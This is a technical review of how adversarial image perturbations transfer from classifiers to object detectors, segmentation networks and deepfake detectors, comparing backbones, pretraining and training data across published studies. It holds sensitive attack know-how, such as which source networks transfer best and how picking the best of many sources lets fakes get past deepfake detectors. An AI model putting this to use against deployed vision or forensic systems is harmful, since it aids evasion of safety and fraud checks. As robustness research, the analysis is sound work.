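In newer measurements, the damage ranges from slight to near-total failure, depending on how closely the target's backbone matches the source model's. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a classifier-to-detector test. Its perturbations were made on CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions and is not an ImageNet classifier. They were tested on a DenseCLIP detector, a Mask R-CNN fine-tuned from the same CLIP ResNet-50 weights.

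Liu and colleagues ran PGD on CLIP for ten steps with a budget of 8. The share of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 46.2% to 0.1%. The detector's mAP fell only from 24.0 to 20.3, although the same kind of attack computed on the detector itself reduced it to 0.0. Some of this 3.7-point drop may be unrelated to the attack's direction, because Liu and colleagues had no noise control, and noise at a budget of 10 lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 3.9 points in the study by Zeng and colleagues. Starting from the same weights was clearly not enough for strong transfer here.

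The results are very different when the target uses the source's backbone unchanged. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov et al., 2025) trained a classification head and a segmentation head on the same frozen DINOv2 backbone, a self-supervised vision transformer. It then attacked the classification head and measured the segmentation head's mIoU on PASCAL VOC.

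| Attack | Small DINOv2 | Base DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| On the classification head | 19.8 | 14.1 |
| On the backbone's patch features | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| On the segmentation head | 9.2 | 8.9 |

The attack on the classification head did most of the damage that a direct attack on the segmentation head did. For comparison, Pulfer and colleagues used ordinary image changes rather than random noise. The small model still scored 81.2 after JPEG compression at quality 50, for example.

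*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) found the same pattern with an attack that uses no labels. The attack changes how a DINOv2 backbone distributes attention among the parts of an image. With a budget of 8, it reduced the mIoU of a segmentation network built on the small DINOv2 from 0.420 to 0.008 on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes. An attack designed for segmentation reduced it to 0.010. Neither study tested an object detector, and in both, the attacker had access to the target's backbone.

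Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured transfer between 11 detectors and instance segmentation networks, all fine-tuned on road scenes. They ran 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16 on each network and tested the perturbed images on the others. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 30.2 mAP on clean images. Perturbations from the other ten networks lowered this to between 0.3 and 24.7. Because the attack settings were the same, this spread must come from the choice of source network. None of the sources was a classifier, and the attacks also increased box errors, so the lowest scores may overstate how much perturbations made on an ImageNet classifier would lower mAP.

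### Settings that change the measured transfer

The budget has a large effect. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, doubling it from 8 to 16 lowered RetinaNet's score from 22.8 to 5.2. Attacks with the same budget can also differ in average size. Pulfer and colleagues capped each change at 8 but also limited overall distortion to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.6. An attack that moves every pixel value by 16 has a root-mean-square change about six times as large.

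*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) treats untargeted attacks at a budget of 16 as the common test for classifiers, and adds stricter tests because large distortions and easy objectives can make transfer look stronger than it is. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, including one that heavy distortion alone would cause. A targeted attack must cause one particular error, so its success is stronger evidence that the two networks respond alike, but its failure doesn't show that the target network is safe.

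A noise control should match the attack's average size as well as its maximum. Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they scaled their Gaussian noise. Most values in Gaussian noise are much smaller than the largest ones, whereas gradient-sign attacks often change many pixels by the maximum amount allowed, so their noise may have been weaker than the attacks. A stricter control would shuffle the perturbation's values, which keeps their sizes but destroys the pattern.

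Using more steps can also weaken a label attack's transfer from VGG-16, as it did from Inception-v3. When Naseer and colleagues used VGG-16 to attack Inception-ResNet-v2 with a budget of 16, a single FGSM step lowered accuracy from 100% to 42.2%, but ten steps lowered it only to 87.2%. Ten steps with momentum lowered it to 26.1%, and the feature-space attack lowered it to 13.6%. Someone who tested only the plain ten-step attack could have concluded that transfer was weak even between classifiers.

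Resizing can weaken a perturbation before it reaches the backbone. Suppose the four pixels in a 2×2 block change by +8, −8, +8 and −8. If the detector's software halves the image's width and height by averaging each such block, the changes cancel. An attacker can avoid this by computing the perturbation at the detector's input size. This is simple for a feature-space attack, because convolutional layers accept images of any size. A label attack on VGG-16 usually needs an extra resizing step, because that network's final layers require a fixed input size.

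Scoring against the detector's own clean output, as Lu and colleagues did, can also change the size of a drop. Suppose a photograph shows ten objects, and the detector finds six of them on the clean image and three after the attack. The score against the true objects falls by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, while the score against the clean output falls by 50 points, from 100% to 50%. Both scores fall by half in this example, but the relative losses can also differ. If an attack removes only false boxes, the score against the true boxes can rise while the score against the clean output falls.

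### Shared errors without a perturbation

A classifier and a detector can also fail on the same images when nobody has altered individual pixels. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of familiar objects at random positions and angles. For each of 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary poses, they collected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of these poses, compared with about 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with the same confidence.

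The two networks don't share a weight file, so inherited weights cannot explain the overlap. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that biased training photographs are part of the cause, because people tend to photograph objects from familiar angles. ImageNet contains few overturned school buses, and YOLOv3's later training on COCO would not necessarily have added many.

However, the comparison may exaggerate how closely the two networks' errors match. For a typical object, Inception-v3 classified only about 3% of random poses correctly, so the poses it got right were unusually easy. YOLOv3 might fail on most random poses whether or not Inception-v3 does. YOLOv3's failure rate on a random sample of all poses would be a better baseline for the 75.5%.

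## Is the damage larger when the backbones match?

The damage is often larger when the backbones match, but not reliably, and which source classifier is used can matter more than how closely it resembles the target. The main evidence from ImageNet classifiers comes from Lu and colleagues, who made perturbations on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 with a budget of 16. They tested them on five detectors and two segmentation networks, using 1,000 validation images from COCO and 1,000 from PASCAL VOC.

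Three of the detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone. ResNet-152 is a deeper network from the same family. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 have different designs. If a similar backbone makes a perturbation more harmful, switching the source from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 should increase the damage to these three detectors more than to the other two detectors.

### Three classifiers against five detectors

These are the COCO scores (mAP) after 20 steps of PGD on each classifier's label. The last column shows how much lower the score is with ResNet-152 as the source than with Inception-v3.

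| Target | Backbone | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 27.0 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 49% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 27.5 | 15.0 | 10.3 | 45% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 19.1 | 14.7 | 20% |
| SSD | MobileNet | 25.2 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 21% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 46.8 | 39.4 | 33.5 | 16% |

ResNet-152 was a stronger source than Inception-v3 even against SSD and YOLOv3, so matching backbones aren't needed to explain a reduction of about 20%. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN lost far more than that, as we would expect if matching backbones increased the damage. RetinaNet has the same backbone architecture but lost no more than SSD did.

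Perturbations made on VGG-16 did the most damage to detectors with each of the five backbones, although VGG-16 matches none of them. Compared with perturbations made on Inception-v3, those made on ResNet-152, which is related to Faster R-CNN's backbone, lowered that detector's score by a further 13.2 points, and those made on the unrelated VGG-16 lowered it by a further 17.3.

The pattern was similar on the PASCAL VOC images. Faster R-CNN's score was 58% lower with ResNet-152 than with Inception-v3, RetinaNet's was 17% lower, and SSD's was 12% lower.

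### Could something else explain the gap?

Lu and colleagues don't report clean scores for COCO or PASCAL VOC, and published scores are a poor substitute because they may use a different metric. YOLOv3 still had an mAP of 46.8 after the Inception-v3 attack, well above its published clean score on COCO's averaged measure, so the mAP Lu and colleagues report is probably closer to AP50.

Their supplement has a better baseline. It repeats the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, scored against each target's own clean output. These are the results for 20-step PGD:

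| Target | Clean | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100 | 25.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 100 | 25.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| RetinaNet | 100 | 36.6 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| SSD | 100 | 33.9 | 27.0 | 19.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 100 | 51.3 | 40.8 | 31.6 |
| DeepLabv3 (mIoU) | 100 | 47.3 | 39.5 | 30.3 |
| FCN (mIoU) | 100 | 37.5 | 31.1 | 24.6 |

The pattern is the same, so differences in clean accuracy don't explain it.

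Image size could explain part of the difference in damage. Lu and colleagues used 224 by 224 pixel images for VGG-16 and ResNet-152 but 299 by 299 for Inception-v3, so switching from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 also changes how much a detector enlarges or shrinks the perturbation. VGG-16 and ResNet-152 are easier to compare because their images were the same size, and perturbations made on the network unrelated to the detector's backbone did more damage.

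According to the supplement by Lu and colleagues, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN came from torchvision, PyTorch's model library, while RetinaNet, SSD and YOLOv3 came from three separate projects written for Keras, another framework. Besides its head, RetinaNet may therefore have differed from the first two in its ResNet-50 weights, image scaling or resizing. Mask R-CNN is also an extension of Faster R-CNN, so their two large reductions are closer to one observation than two.

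The software can't be the whole explanation, because both segmentation networks also came from torchvision but showed no large reduction. Their ResNet-101 backbones are closer in depth to ResNet-152 than ResNet-50 is. On COCO, DeepLabv3 scored 49.4 mIoU with Inception-v3 as the source, 45.2 with ResNet-152 and 37.8 with VGG-16. FCN, an older segmentation network, scored 36.8, 30.7 and 26.7. Switching the source from Inception-v3 to the related ResNet-152 lowered the two networks' scores by 9% and 17%. SSD's score fell by more, although mIoU and mAP may respond differently to the same damage.

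These results can't show whether shared weights matter, because no source shares a weight file with any target.

### Does a stronger attack change the ranking?

Lu and colleagues also compared dispersion reduction, their attack that flattens a feature map, with three label attacks designed to transfer better than PGD. MI-FGSM adds momentum. DIM uses momentum and transforms the image at random between steps. TI-DIM does both and averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image.

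Across all source models, detectors and both datasets, dispersion reduction reduced mAP to an average of 12.8, compared with 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best of the label attacks. However, the TI-DIM average combines runs of 20 small steps with runs of 100 larger ones, while dispersion reduction always used 100 larger steps. With equal settings, TI-DIM averages 14.7, which halves the gap to about two points. The choice of source model mattered more than the choice between these two attacks, as dispersion reduction averaged 9.8 with VGG-16, 11.1 with ResNet-152 and 17.5 with Inception-v3. On the segmentation networks, dispersion reduction averaged 20.0 mIoU, compared with 25.9 for DIM, the best label attack on those networks.

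With dispersion reduction, matching backbones predict the COCO results even less well:

| Target | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 8.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Mask R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 9.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| RetinaNet (ResNet-50) | 8.5 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| SSD (MobileNet) | 9.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 24.2 | 22.7 | 19.8 |

Switching the source classifier from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 reduced SSD's score by 48% and RetinaNet's by 20%, although RetinaNet is the one whose backbone is related to ResNet-152. ResNet-152 did slightly more damage than VGG-16 to Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, but both detectors' scores are so close to zero that the difference means little.

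Lu and colleagues also attacked all three classifiers at once. If each architecture had its own weaknesses, adding ResNet-152 to the attack on VGG-16 should have made it more effective against the ResNet-50 detectors. But Faster R-CNN scored 2.53 after the combined attack and 2.46 after the attack on VGG-16 alone. The VGG-16 attack had already left little room for further damage, so this is only weak evidence against a benefit from matching backbones.

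Under dispersion reduction, VGG-16 was still the most damaging source at the lower budget of 8. With 20 steps, YOLOv3 scored 31.5 with VGG-16 as the source, 33.6 with ResNet-152 and 41.1 with Inception-v3. DeepLabv3's results show that the benefit of a related backbone can change with the budget. ResNet-152 did more damage than Inception-v3 at a budget of 8 (36.5 against 42.1 mIoU), but slightly less at 16 (26.7 against 25.8).

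VGG-16's perturbations also remained effective when they covered less of the image. Lu and colleagues limited the attack to a box half the width and half the height of the feature map, placed where the features were strongest, and discarded the perturbation outside the matching part of the image. This raised Faster R-CNN's score only from 2.9 to 3.2 when VGG-16 was the source, compared with a rise from 10.5 to 15.5 when Inception-v3 was the source.

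### Google's image recognition services

Lu and colleagues also tried perturbations from VGG-16 and ResNet-152 on Google Cloud Vision, without knowing what networks it used. They scored 100 images per dataset against Google's output on the clean images, so the clean score was again 100. These are the results for dispersion reduction:

| Google service | Measure | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
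| Image labels | Accuracy (%) | 23 | 25 |
| Object detection | mAP | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Explicit content | Accuracy (%) | 35 | 31 |
| Text location | Average precision | 20.9 | 34.6 |
| Word recognition | Words correct (%) | 4.1 | 9.5 |

Google's object detector lost about two-thirds of its score with either source. This suggests an attacker doesn't need to know a detector's backbone to do serious damage, although Google's may have resembled one of the sources by chance. With only 100 images, the gap of four percentage points for explicit content could easily be noise.

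The label attacks did less damage to the object detector. MI-FGSM left it at 42.6 with VGG-16 and 41.0 with ResNet-152, while DIM left it at 36.5 and 46.7.

### Matching the backbone but not the task

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of the backbone more directly in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They made the perturbations on detectors and segmentation networks, not classifiers. Some source and target networks had the same backbone but different tasks, and others had the same task but different backbones.

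The attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), chooses a random wrong class for every candidate box or pixel. At each step, it changes the image to raise the scores of the wrong classes and lower those of the correct ones, ignoring boxes and pixels that the network already misclassifies. It stops when the network misclassifies all of them, or after 150 steps for detectors and 200 for segmentation networks.

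The table shows mAP for Faster R-CNN and mIoU for FCN on 687 PASCAL VOC images. ZF and AlexNet are older, smaller backbones than VGG-16.

| Source | Faster R-CNN, ZF | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | FCN, AlexNet | FCN, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 56.8 | 68.9 | 35.7 | 54.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZF | 5.1 | 66.6 | 31.7 | 51.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 55.0 | 7.2 | 34.5 | 43.1 |
| FCN, AlexNet | 55.6 | 68.6 | 4.0 | 54.1 |
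| FCN, VGG-16 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 34.0 | 4.1 |

Perturbations did more damage between networks with the same backbone than between networks with the same task. Those made on the segmentation network with a VGG-16 backbone lowered the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN detector's score by 12.6 points, while those made on another Faster R-CNN, with a ZF backbone, lowered it by only 2.3. In the reverse direction, perturbations made on the VGG-16 detector lowered the VGG-16 segmentation network's score by 11.8 points, while those made on the AlexNet segmentation network lowered it by 0.8.

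A test on two versions of DeepLab with different backbones supports this. Perturbations made on FCN with a VGG-16 backbone lowered DeepLab's mIoU from 70.7 to 45.2 when it also used VGG-16, but only from 76.1 to 74.0 when it used ResNet-101.

Xie and colleagues also ruled out the size of the perturbations as the cause of the damage. When they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, the VGG-16 detector's score fell only from 69.1 to 68.7, while the unshuffled perturbations lowered it to 5.9.

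However, their perturbations were very small, with a root-mean-square change of less than 1 per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale. Like DeepFool, DAG stops once it has fooled the source model, which may also make it transfer poorly. A stronger attack might have depended less on the backbone.

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that perturbations made on the detector YOLOv8x had an 80% success rate against a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone and 84% against RetinaNet. DAG, another attack, reached only 16% in the same comparison. In the paper's other tests, the success rate is the share of the detector's clean mAP that the attack removes.

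Adding perturbations together also increased the damage to a detector whose backbone was not used to make them. Xie and colleagues tested R-FCN, which has a ResNet-101 backbone, on 110 images. The best single perturbation lowered its score from 80.2 to 73.9, while the sum of four perturbations from the networks in the table lowered it to 64.5. The summed perturbation was larger than any of the four, though still small.

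### How close must the match be?

In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared exact architecture matches with matches in architecture family. They attacked segmentation networks with a perturbation budget of about 8 and measured mIoU on PASCAL VOC. PSPNet and DeepLabv3 are different segmentation designs that can use the same ResNet backbones.

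| Target | Clean | From PSPNet, ResNet-50 | From FCN, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 6.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 80.6 | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 40.3 |

Perturbations made on the PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone nearly destroyed the output of the DeepLabv3 with the same backbone. They did much less damage to a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone, where they were only slightly more harmful than perturbations from VGG-16. Sharing only a backbone family added little damage here, which may be why ResNet-152 had no consistent advantage in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

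Gu and colleagues then resized the image at random during the attack so that the perturbation worked at several scales. The ResNet-101 version of PSPNet fell to 16.1 with the ResNet-50 source and to 20.4 with the VGG-16 source. The perturbations still did the most damage when the match was exact, lowering the ResNet-50 DeepLabv3 to 2.6, but their effect now depended much less on the match.

Chen and colleagues found more transfer between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 in road-scene tests with a budget of 16. The table shows the mAP of three versions of Faster R-CNN after attacks on instance segmentation networks. Swin is a transformer backbone, and Mask2Former is a segmentation network.

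| Source | Target with ResNet-50 | Target with ResNet-101 | Target with Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 30.2 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 20.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 18.6 |
| Mask2Former, Swin | 24.7 | 25.0 | 22.4 |

Perturbations made on the two ResNet classifiers did almost equal damage to the ResNet-50 detector. The ResNet-101 detector's score under perturbations from the ResNet-101 classifier was less than half its score under those from the other ResNet classifier.

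Perturbations made on the Swin classifier damaged the Swin detector less than those from any other source, even though the backbones matched. They were generally weak, leaving the two ResNet detectors with more than 80% of their scores and the Swin detector with 70%. The match increased the damage, but not enough to make up for this weakness.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone affects transfer more than the rest of the detector does. Perturbations made on a Faster R-CNN with a Swin backbone lowered the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's score to 18.4, while those made on a RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered it to 0.3. But perturbations made on the two ResNet-50 segmentation networks lowered it only to 8.8, so something other than the backbone must also affect transfer.

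### SSD detectors with four backbones

Nakka and Salzmann also tested ImageNet classifiers as sources. They attacked four versions of SSD using generators trained against the middle-layer features of five classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 16. The table shows mAP on the 4,952 PASCAL VOC test images for generators trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Source | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | SSD, EfficientNet | SSD, MobileNetV3 |
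|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 68.1 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 55.4 |
| VGG-16 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| SqueezeNet | 13.1 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 6.2 |

Perturbations made on DenseNet-121, which matches none of the four detector backbones, did the most damage to every detector. A match made some difference for perturbations made on VGG-16, which left the VGG-16 detector with 12% of its clean score and the others with 16% to 19%. Those made on ResNet-152 did not damage the ResNet-50 detector more than the EfficientNet detector, leaving them with 11% and 10% of their clean scores.

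The generator's training images could also matter as much as matching backbones. When Nakka and Salzmann trained the VGG-16 generator on comics instead of ImageNet photographs, the VGG-16 detector's score fell to 3.6, its lowest in any of their tests.

Two details of the set-up make these scores harder to interpret. According to their supplement, Nakka and Salzmann counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, so an attack that lowered a box's confidence from 0.6 to 0.4 removed it from the evaluation, even though a more lenient threshold would still have counted it. They also don't say which pretrained weights they started from when training the SSD detectors, so the VGG-16 pair may share a weight file or only an architecture.

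### Why is VGG-16 such a strong source?

Perturbations made on VGG-16 fool detectors with ResNet, Darknet and MobileNet backbones, so a matching backbone can't be the reason they work there. They may transfer because they depend less on details of the source network than perturbations made on other classifiers do.

Gu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet classifiers by varying the number of attack steps. As the steps increased, perturbations from both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 eventually overfit to the source model and transferred less well, but the decline was much steeper for ResNet-50. They attribute the steeper decline to skip connections, which let a ResNet's signal bypass groups of layers. They think a long attack exploits the functions a ResNet learns around these connections, which differ from those other networks learn.

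Their segmentation networks differed even more. Perturbations made on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone began to overfit after about five steps, while those made on an FCN with a VGG-16 backbone showed no overfitting after 10,000 steps.

Lu and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Random image transformations are meant to reduce overfitting, so they should help attacks made on ResNet-152 more than attacks made on VGG-16. With 20 steps of plain PGD, Faster R-CNN's COCO score was 42% higher when the source was ResNet-152 than when it was VGG-16 (13.8 against 9.7). With DIM and TI-DIM, which use these transformations, the gap shrank to 9% (7.0 against 6.4) and 5% (6.8 against 6.5).

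However, Lu and colleagues saw no overfitting in their own attacks on detectors, even after 500 steps. PGD did more damage with all three sources when it took 100 larger steps instead of 20 small ones. The perturbations from ResNet-152 may have transferred less well than those from VGG-16 throughout the attack, without becoming less effective as it continued.

The attacker's choice of loss also seems to matter. Nakka and Salzmann compared their generators with an earlier method, CDA, which trains generators on a label loss. With CDA and ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 was the best source against all four SSD detectors, reducing their scores to 13.5, 12.1, 8.4 and 4.8. With Nakka and Salzmann's feature loss, DenseNet-121 was a better source than VGG-16 against all four. Dispersion reduction, another feature-space attack, likewise let ResNet-152 catch up with VGG-16 against Faster R-CNN.

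In a label attack, the gradient passes through all of a ResNet's later layers, while a feature-space attack can compute its loss at a middle layer and skip the later ones. If the later layers make the gradient more specific to the source model, VGG-16's advantage would be largest in label attacks. None of these studies tested that directly.

The average size of the perturbations could also affect the damage. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) found that perturbations made on SSD transferred better than those made on other detectors, and attributed this to their larger distortion. Lu and colleagues set the same maximum perturbation size for every source model, but the average size could still have differed between VGG-16 and ResNet-152.

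### Does an exact match in architecture hide a match in weights?

Several of the strongest results above come from pairs in which the classifier and detector have the same backbone architecture. Developers usually start from public ImageNet weights, so both models in such a pair may also have started from the same weight file.

Xie and colleagues made perturbations on a Faster R-CNN detector that used a ZF backbone and was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007. These perturbations lowered the score of another ZF version from 56.0 to 25.4. The second detector was trained on separate images from PASCAL VOC 2012, so shared detection data can't explain the transfer. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the shared architecture, but the detectors probably also started from the same ImageNet weights.

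A known match in weights doesn't guarantee a large effect either. In the CLIP experiment by Liu and colleagues, the detector lost only 3.7 points. Perturbations made on VGG-16 did far more damage to Faster R-CNN without any shared weights, but they used twice the budget and twice as many steps. CLIP's pretraining also differs from ImageNet classification, so the two results don't show how much shared weights add to the damage.

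The closest evidence on that question comes from classifiers, including deepfake classifiers, which are networks that spot faked images.

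## Does shared architecture, shared pretraining or shared data matter most?

Which matters most depends on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026), a shared backbone architecture increased transfer most under one attack, while shared pretraining and shared training data increased it most under another. The study used deepfake classifiers, not object detectors, but it separates these influences much better than the detector experiments above.

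### Sixty classifiers with known histories

Mamede and colleagues trained one classifier for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three backbones are convolutional networks (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three are transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Each model was pretrained on either ImageNet classification or face recognition, then fully fine-tuned on real and faked faces. Four of the training sets each contain one kind of fake: swapped, reenacted, fully synthetic or edited faces. The fifth combines all four kinds, and all five sets contain the same real faces.

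They then perturbed 2,000 fake images, with a budget of 8, to make each classifier accept them as authentic. They tried every perturbation on the other 59 classifiers, giving 60 × 59 = 3,540 source-target pairs per attack. The success rate is the share of fakes that the target recognised before the attack but accepted as authentic after it. Both attacks fooled the source itself more than 99% of the time on average, so a low transfer rate doesn't mean the attack failed on its source.

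One of the attacks, AutoAttack, is a standard set of attacks run together. The version used here combined PGD with an automatically adjusted step size, a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a random search that alters square patches without using gradients.

The other is a Carlini-Wagner attack with random transformations. It uses a margin m, which is the log-odds the classifier gives to "fake" minus the log-odds at its decision threshold. A negative margin means that the classifier accepts the image as authentic. The attack solves

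minimise the average over T of max( m(T(x + δ)) + 1, 0 )

where T is a random combination of a slight rotation, shift, change of scale and added noise. Each of the 100 steps averages over ten such transformations. The loss reaches zero only when the transformed copies all have margins of −1 or lower. If the threshold is a probability of 50%, a margin of −1 means that the classifier gives the image a 27% probability of being fake. The perturbation therefore has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, and with some room to spare.

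### How the matched comparisons work

Pairs with the same backbone might also differ from other pairs in their pretraining or training data, so a plain average could mislead. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that were alike in everything except the property in question. For the backbone, the procedure is:

1. Fix the pretraining and training set of the source, and those of the target. The source might have ImageNet pretraining and swapped faces, and the target ImageNet pretraining and edited faces.
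2. List the 36 pairs that six source backbones and six target backbones allow. In 6 of them the backbones match, and in 30 they don't.
3. Subtract the average success rate of the 30 from that of the 6.
4. Repeat this for every other choice in step 1, and average the differences.

Here is an invented example with only two backbones:

| Source | ResNet-34 target | Swin-T target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 30% | 6% |
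| Swin-T | 4% | 26% |

The matching pairs average 28% and the others 5%, so the same backbone adds 23 percentage points in this group.

Step 1 allows 100 choices. In ten of them, the source and target have the same pretraining and training set, so a matching backbone would make them the same classifier. Excluding these leaves 90 comparisons. The comparisons for the other properties work the same way, except that the one for architecture family (convolutional network or transformer) excludes pairs with the same backbone, and the one for training data excludes classifiers trained on all four kinds of fake.

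### What each shared property adds

These are the average effects in percentage points of attack success, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Source and target share | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone architecture | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
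| Architecture family | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

Under AutoAttack, sharing a backbone increases transfer more than twice as much as sharing anything else. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, it has only the third-largest effect. This attack transfers better overall, which could enlarge every effect, but the backbone's effect was 8.86 points smaller than under AutoAttack, while the effects of pretraining and training data were 11.86 and 15.84 points larger. All three changes are statistically significant. The order of pretraining and training data under the Carlini-Wagner attack is less certain, because their intervals overlap widely and Mamede and colleagues did not test the difference between them.

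Overlapping training images don't guarantee transfer. Some classifiers were trained only on edited faces, and others on a combined set that included all of those faces. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, transfer between these two groups averaged 13% to 14%, while the corresponding averages for the other three kinds of fake were 24% or higher.

Mamede and colleagues also checked whether some groups of backbones were better sources of perturbations than others. Perturbations transferred about equally well in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers, and between the two pretraining groups. This doesn't rule out a single unusually good source such as VGG-16, which was not among the six backbones tested.

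### Why the order may change

A perturbation that only has to work on one exact image can depend on fine details of how the source network processes pixels, which a network with the same layers may share but one with a different layout may not. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes random transformations as a way to prevent overfitting to the source network. They disrupt perturbations that depend on such details and favour patterns that survive small changes. If the surviving patterns come from the training images, shared data should matter more and shared layers less.

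Random resizing had earlier produced a similar change in segmentation networks, making a perturbation's effect depend less on an exact match in architecture. But the two attacks on the deepfake classifiers also differ in their loss, their search method and the margin that the Carlini-Wagner attack requires. Mamede and colleagues did not test the transformations separately or compare the classifiers' gradients or features, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

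### Where do shared weights come in?

Two of these classifiers started from the same weights if they share both their backbone architecture and their pretraining. None of the four effects measures that combination alone:

- In 40 of the 90 backbone comparisons, the matching pairs share weights. In the other 50, one backbone learned from ImageNet and the other from faces.
- Of the 870 pretraining comparisons, only 120 involve shared weights. The rest are between different architectures.
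- None of the 132 training-data comparisons involves shared weights, because two classifiers with the same backbone, pretraining and training set would be the same classifier.

The 19.03-point effect of shared training data under the Carlini-Wagner attack therefore came entirely from pairs of networks that did not start from the same weight file.

The paper and its supplement give no average for pairs that share both architecture and pretraining, although anyone could calculate it from the pairwise results that Mamede and colleagues released. Their published averages still set limits on it. Under AutoAttack, the 1,800 pairs with different pretraining had an average success rate of at most 3%. Only 300 of those pairs have the same architecture, so even if they accounted for every success, their average could not exceed 18%. All the same-architecture pairs together must average at least 22.34%,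 because that is how far they exceeded the others. The 240 pairs that share weights must then average about 28% or more. The same kind of arithmetic gives the other limits:

| Source and target share | Pairs | Average success under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and pretraining (same weights) | 240 | At least 28% |
| Architecture only | 300 | At most 18% |
| Pretraining only | 1,500 | At most 10% |
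| Neither | 1,500 | At most 4% |

Pairs of models with the same starting weights were clearly the most vulnerable under AutoAttack. This is good evidence that having the target's pretrained weights helps an attacker, but it doesn't prove that the weights themselves are the cause. The study had no pairs with the same architecture and pretraining but different random initializations, which it would have needed to test this.

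For the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, the published averages imply that transfer between different architectures averaged at least 18% when the pair shared pretraining and at most 11% when it didn't. Shared pretraining therefore increased transfer even between networks whose weights could not match. The two kinds of pretraining used different images and different tasks, so either difference could be responsible. For most backbones, input scaling and learning rates also differed between the two, which may explain part of the effect.

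### Picking the best of many sources

A single source chosen without regard to the target did little damage on average. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many fakes got past the target if an attacker could use whichever source worked best for each image:

| Sources | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, average over all sources | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best of all 59 | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
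| Best of those without the target's backbone or full training set | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

The last row again shows how much AutoAttack depends on a close match. Removing the similar sources cut AutoAttack's success by about two-thirds and the Carlini-Wagner attack's by less than a third. Having fewer sources inevitably lowers success somewhat, but both attacks lost the same number.

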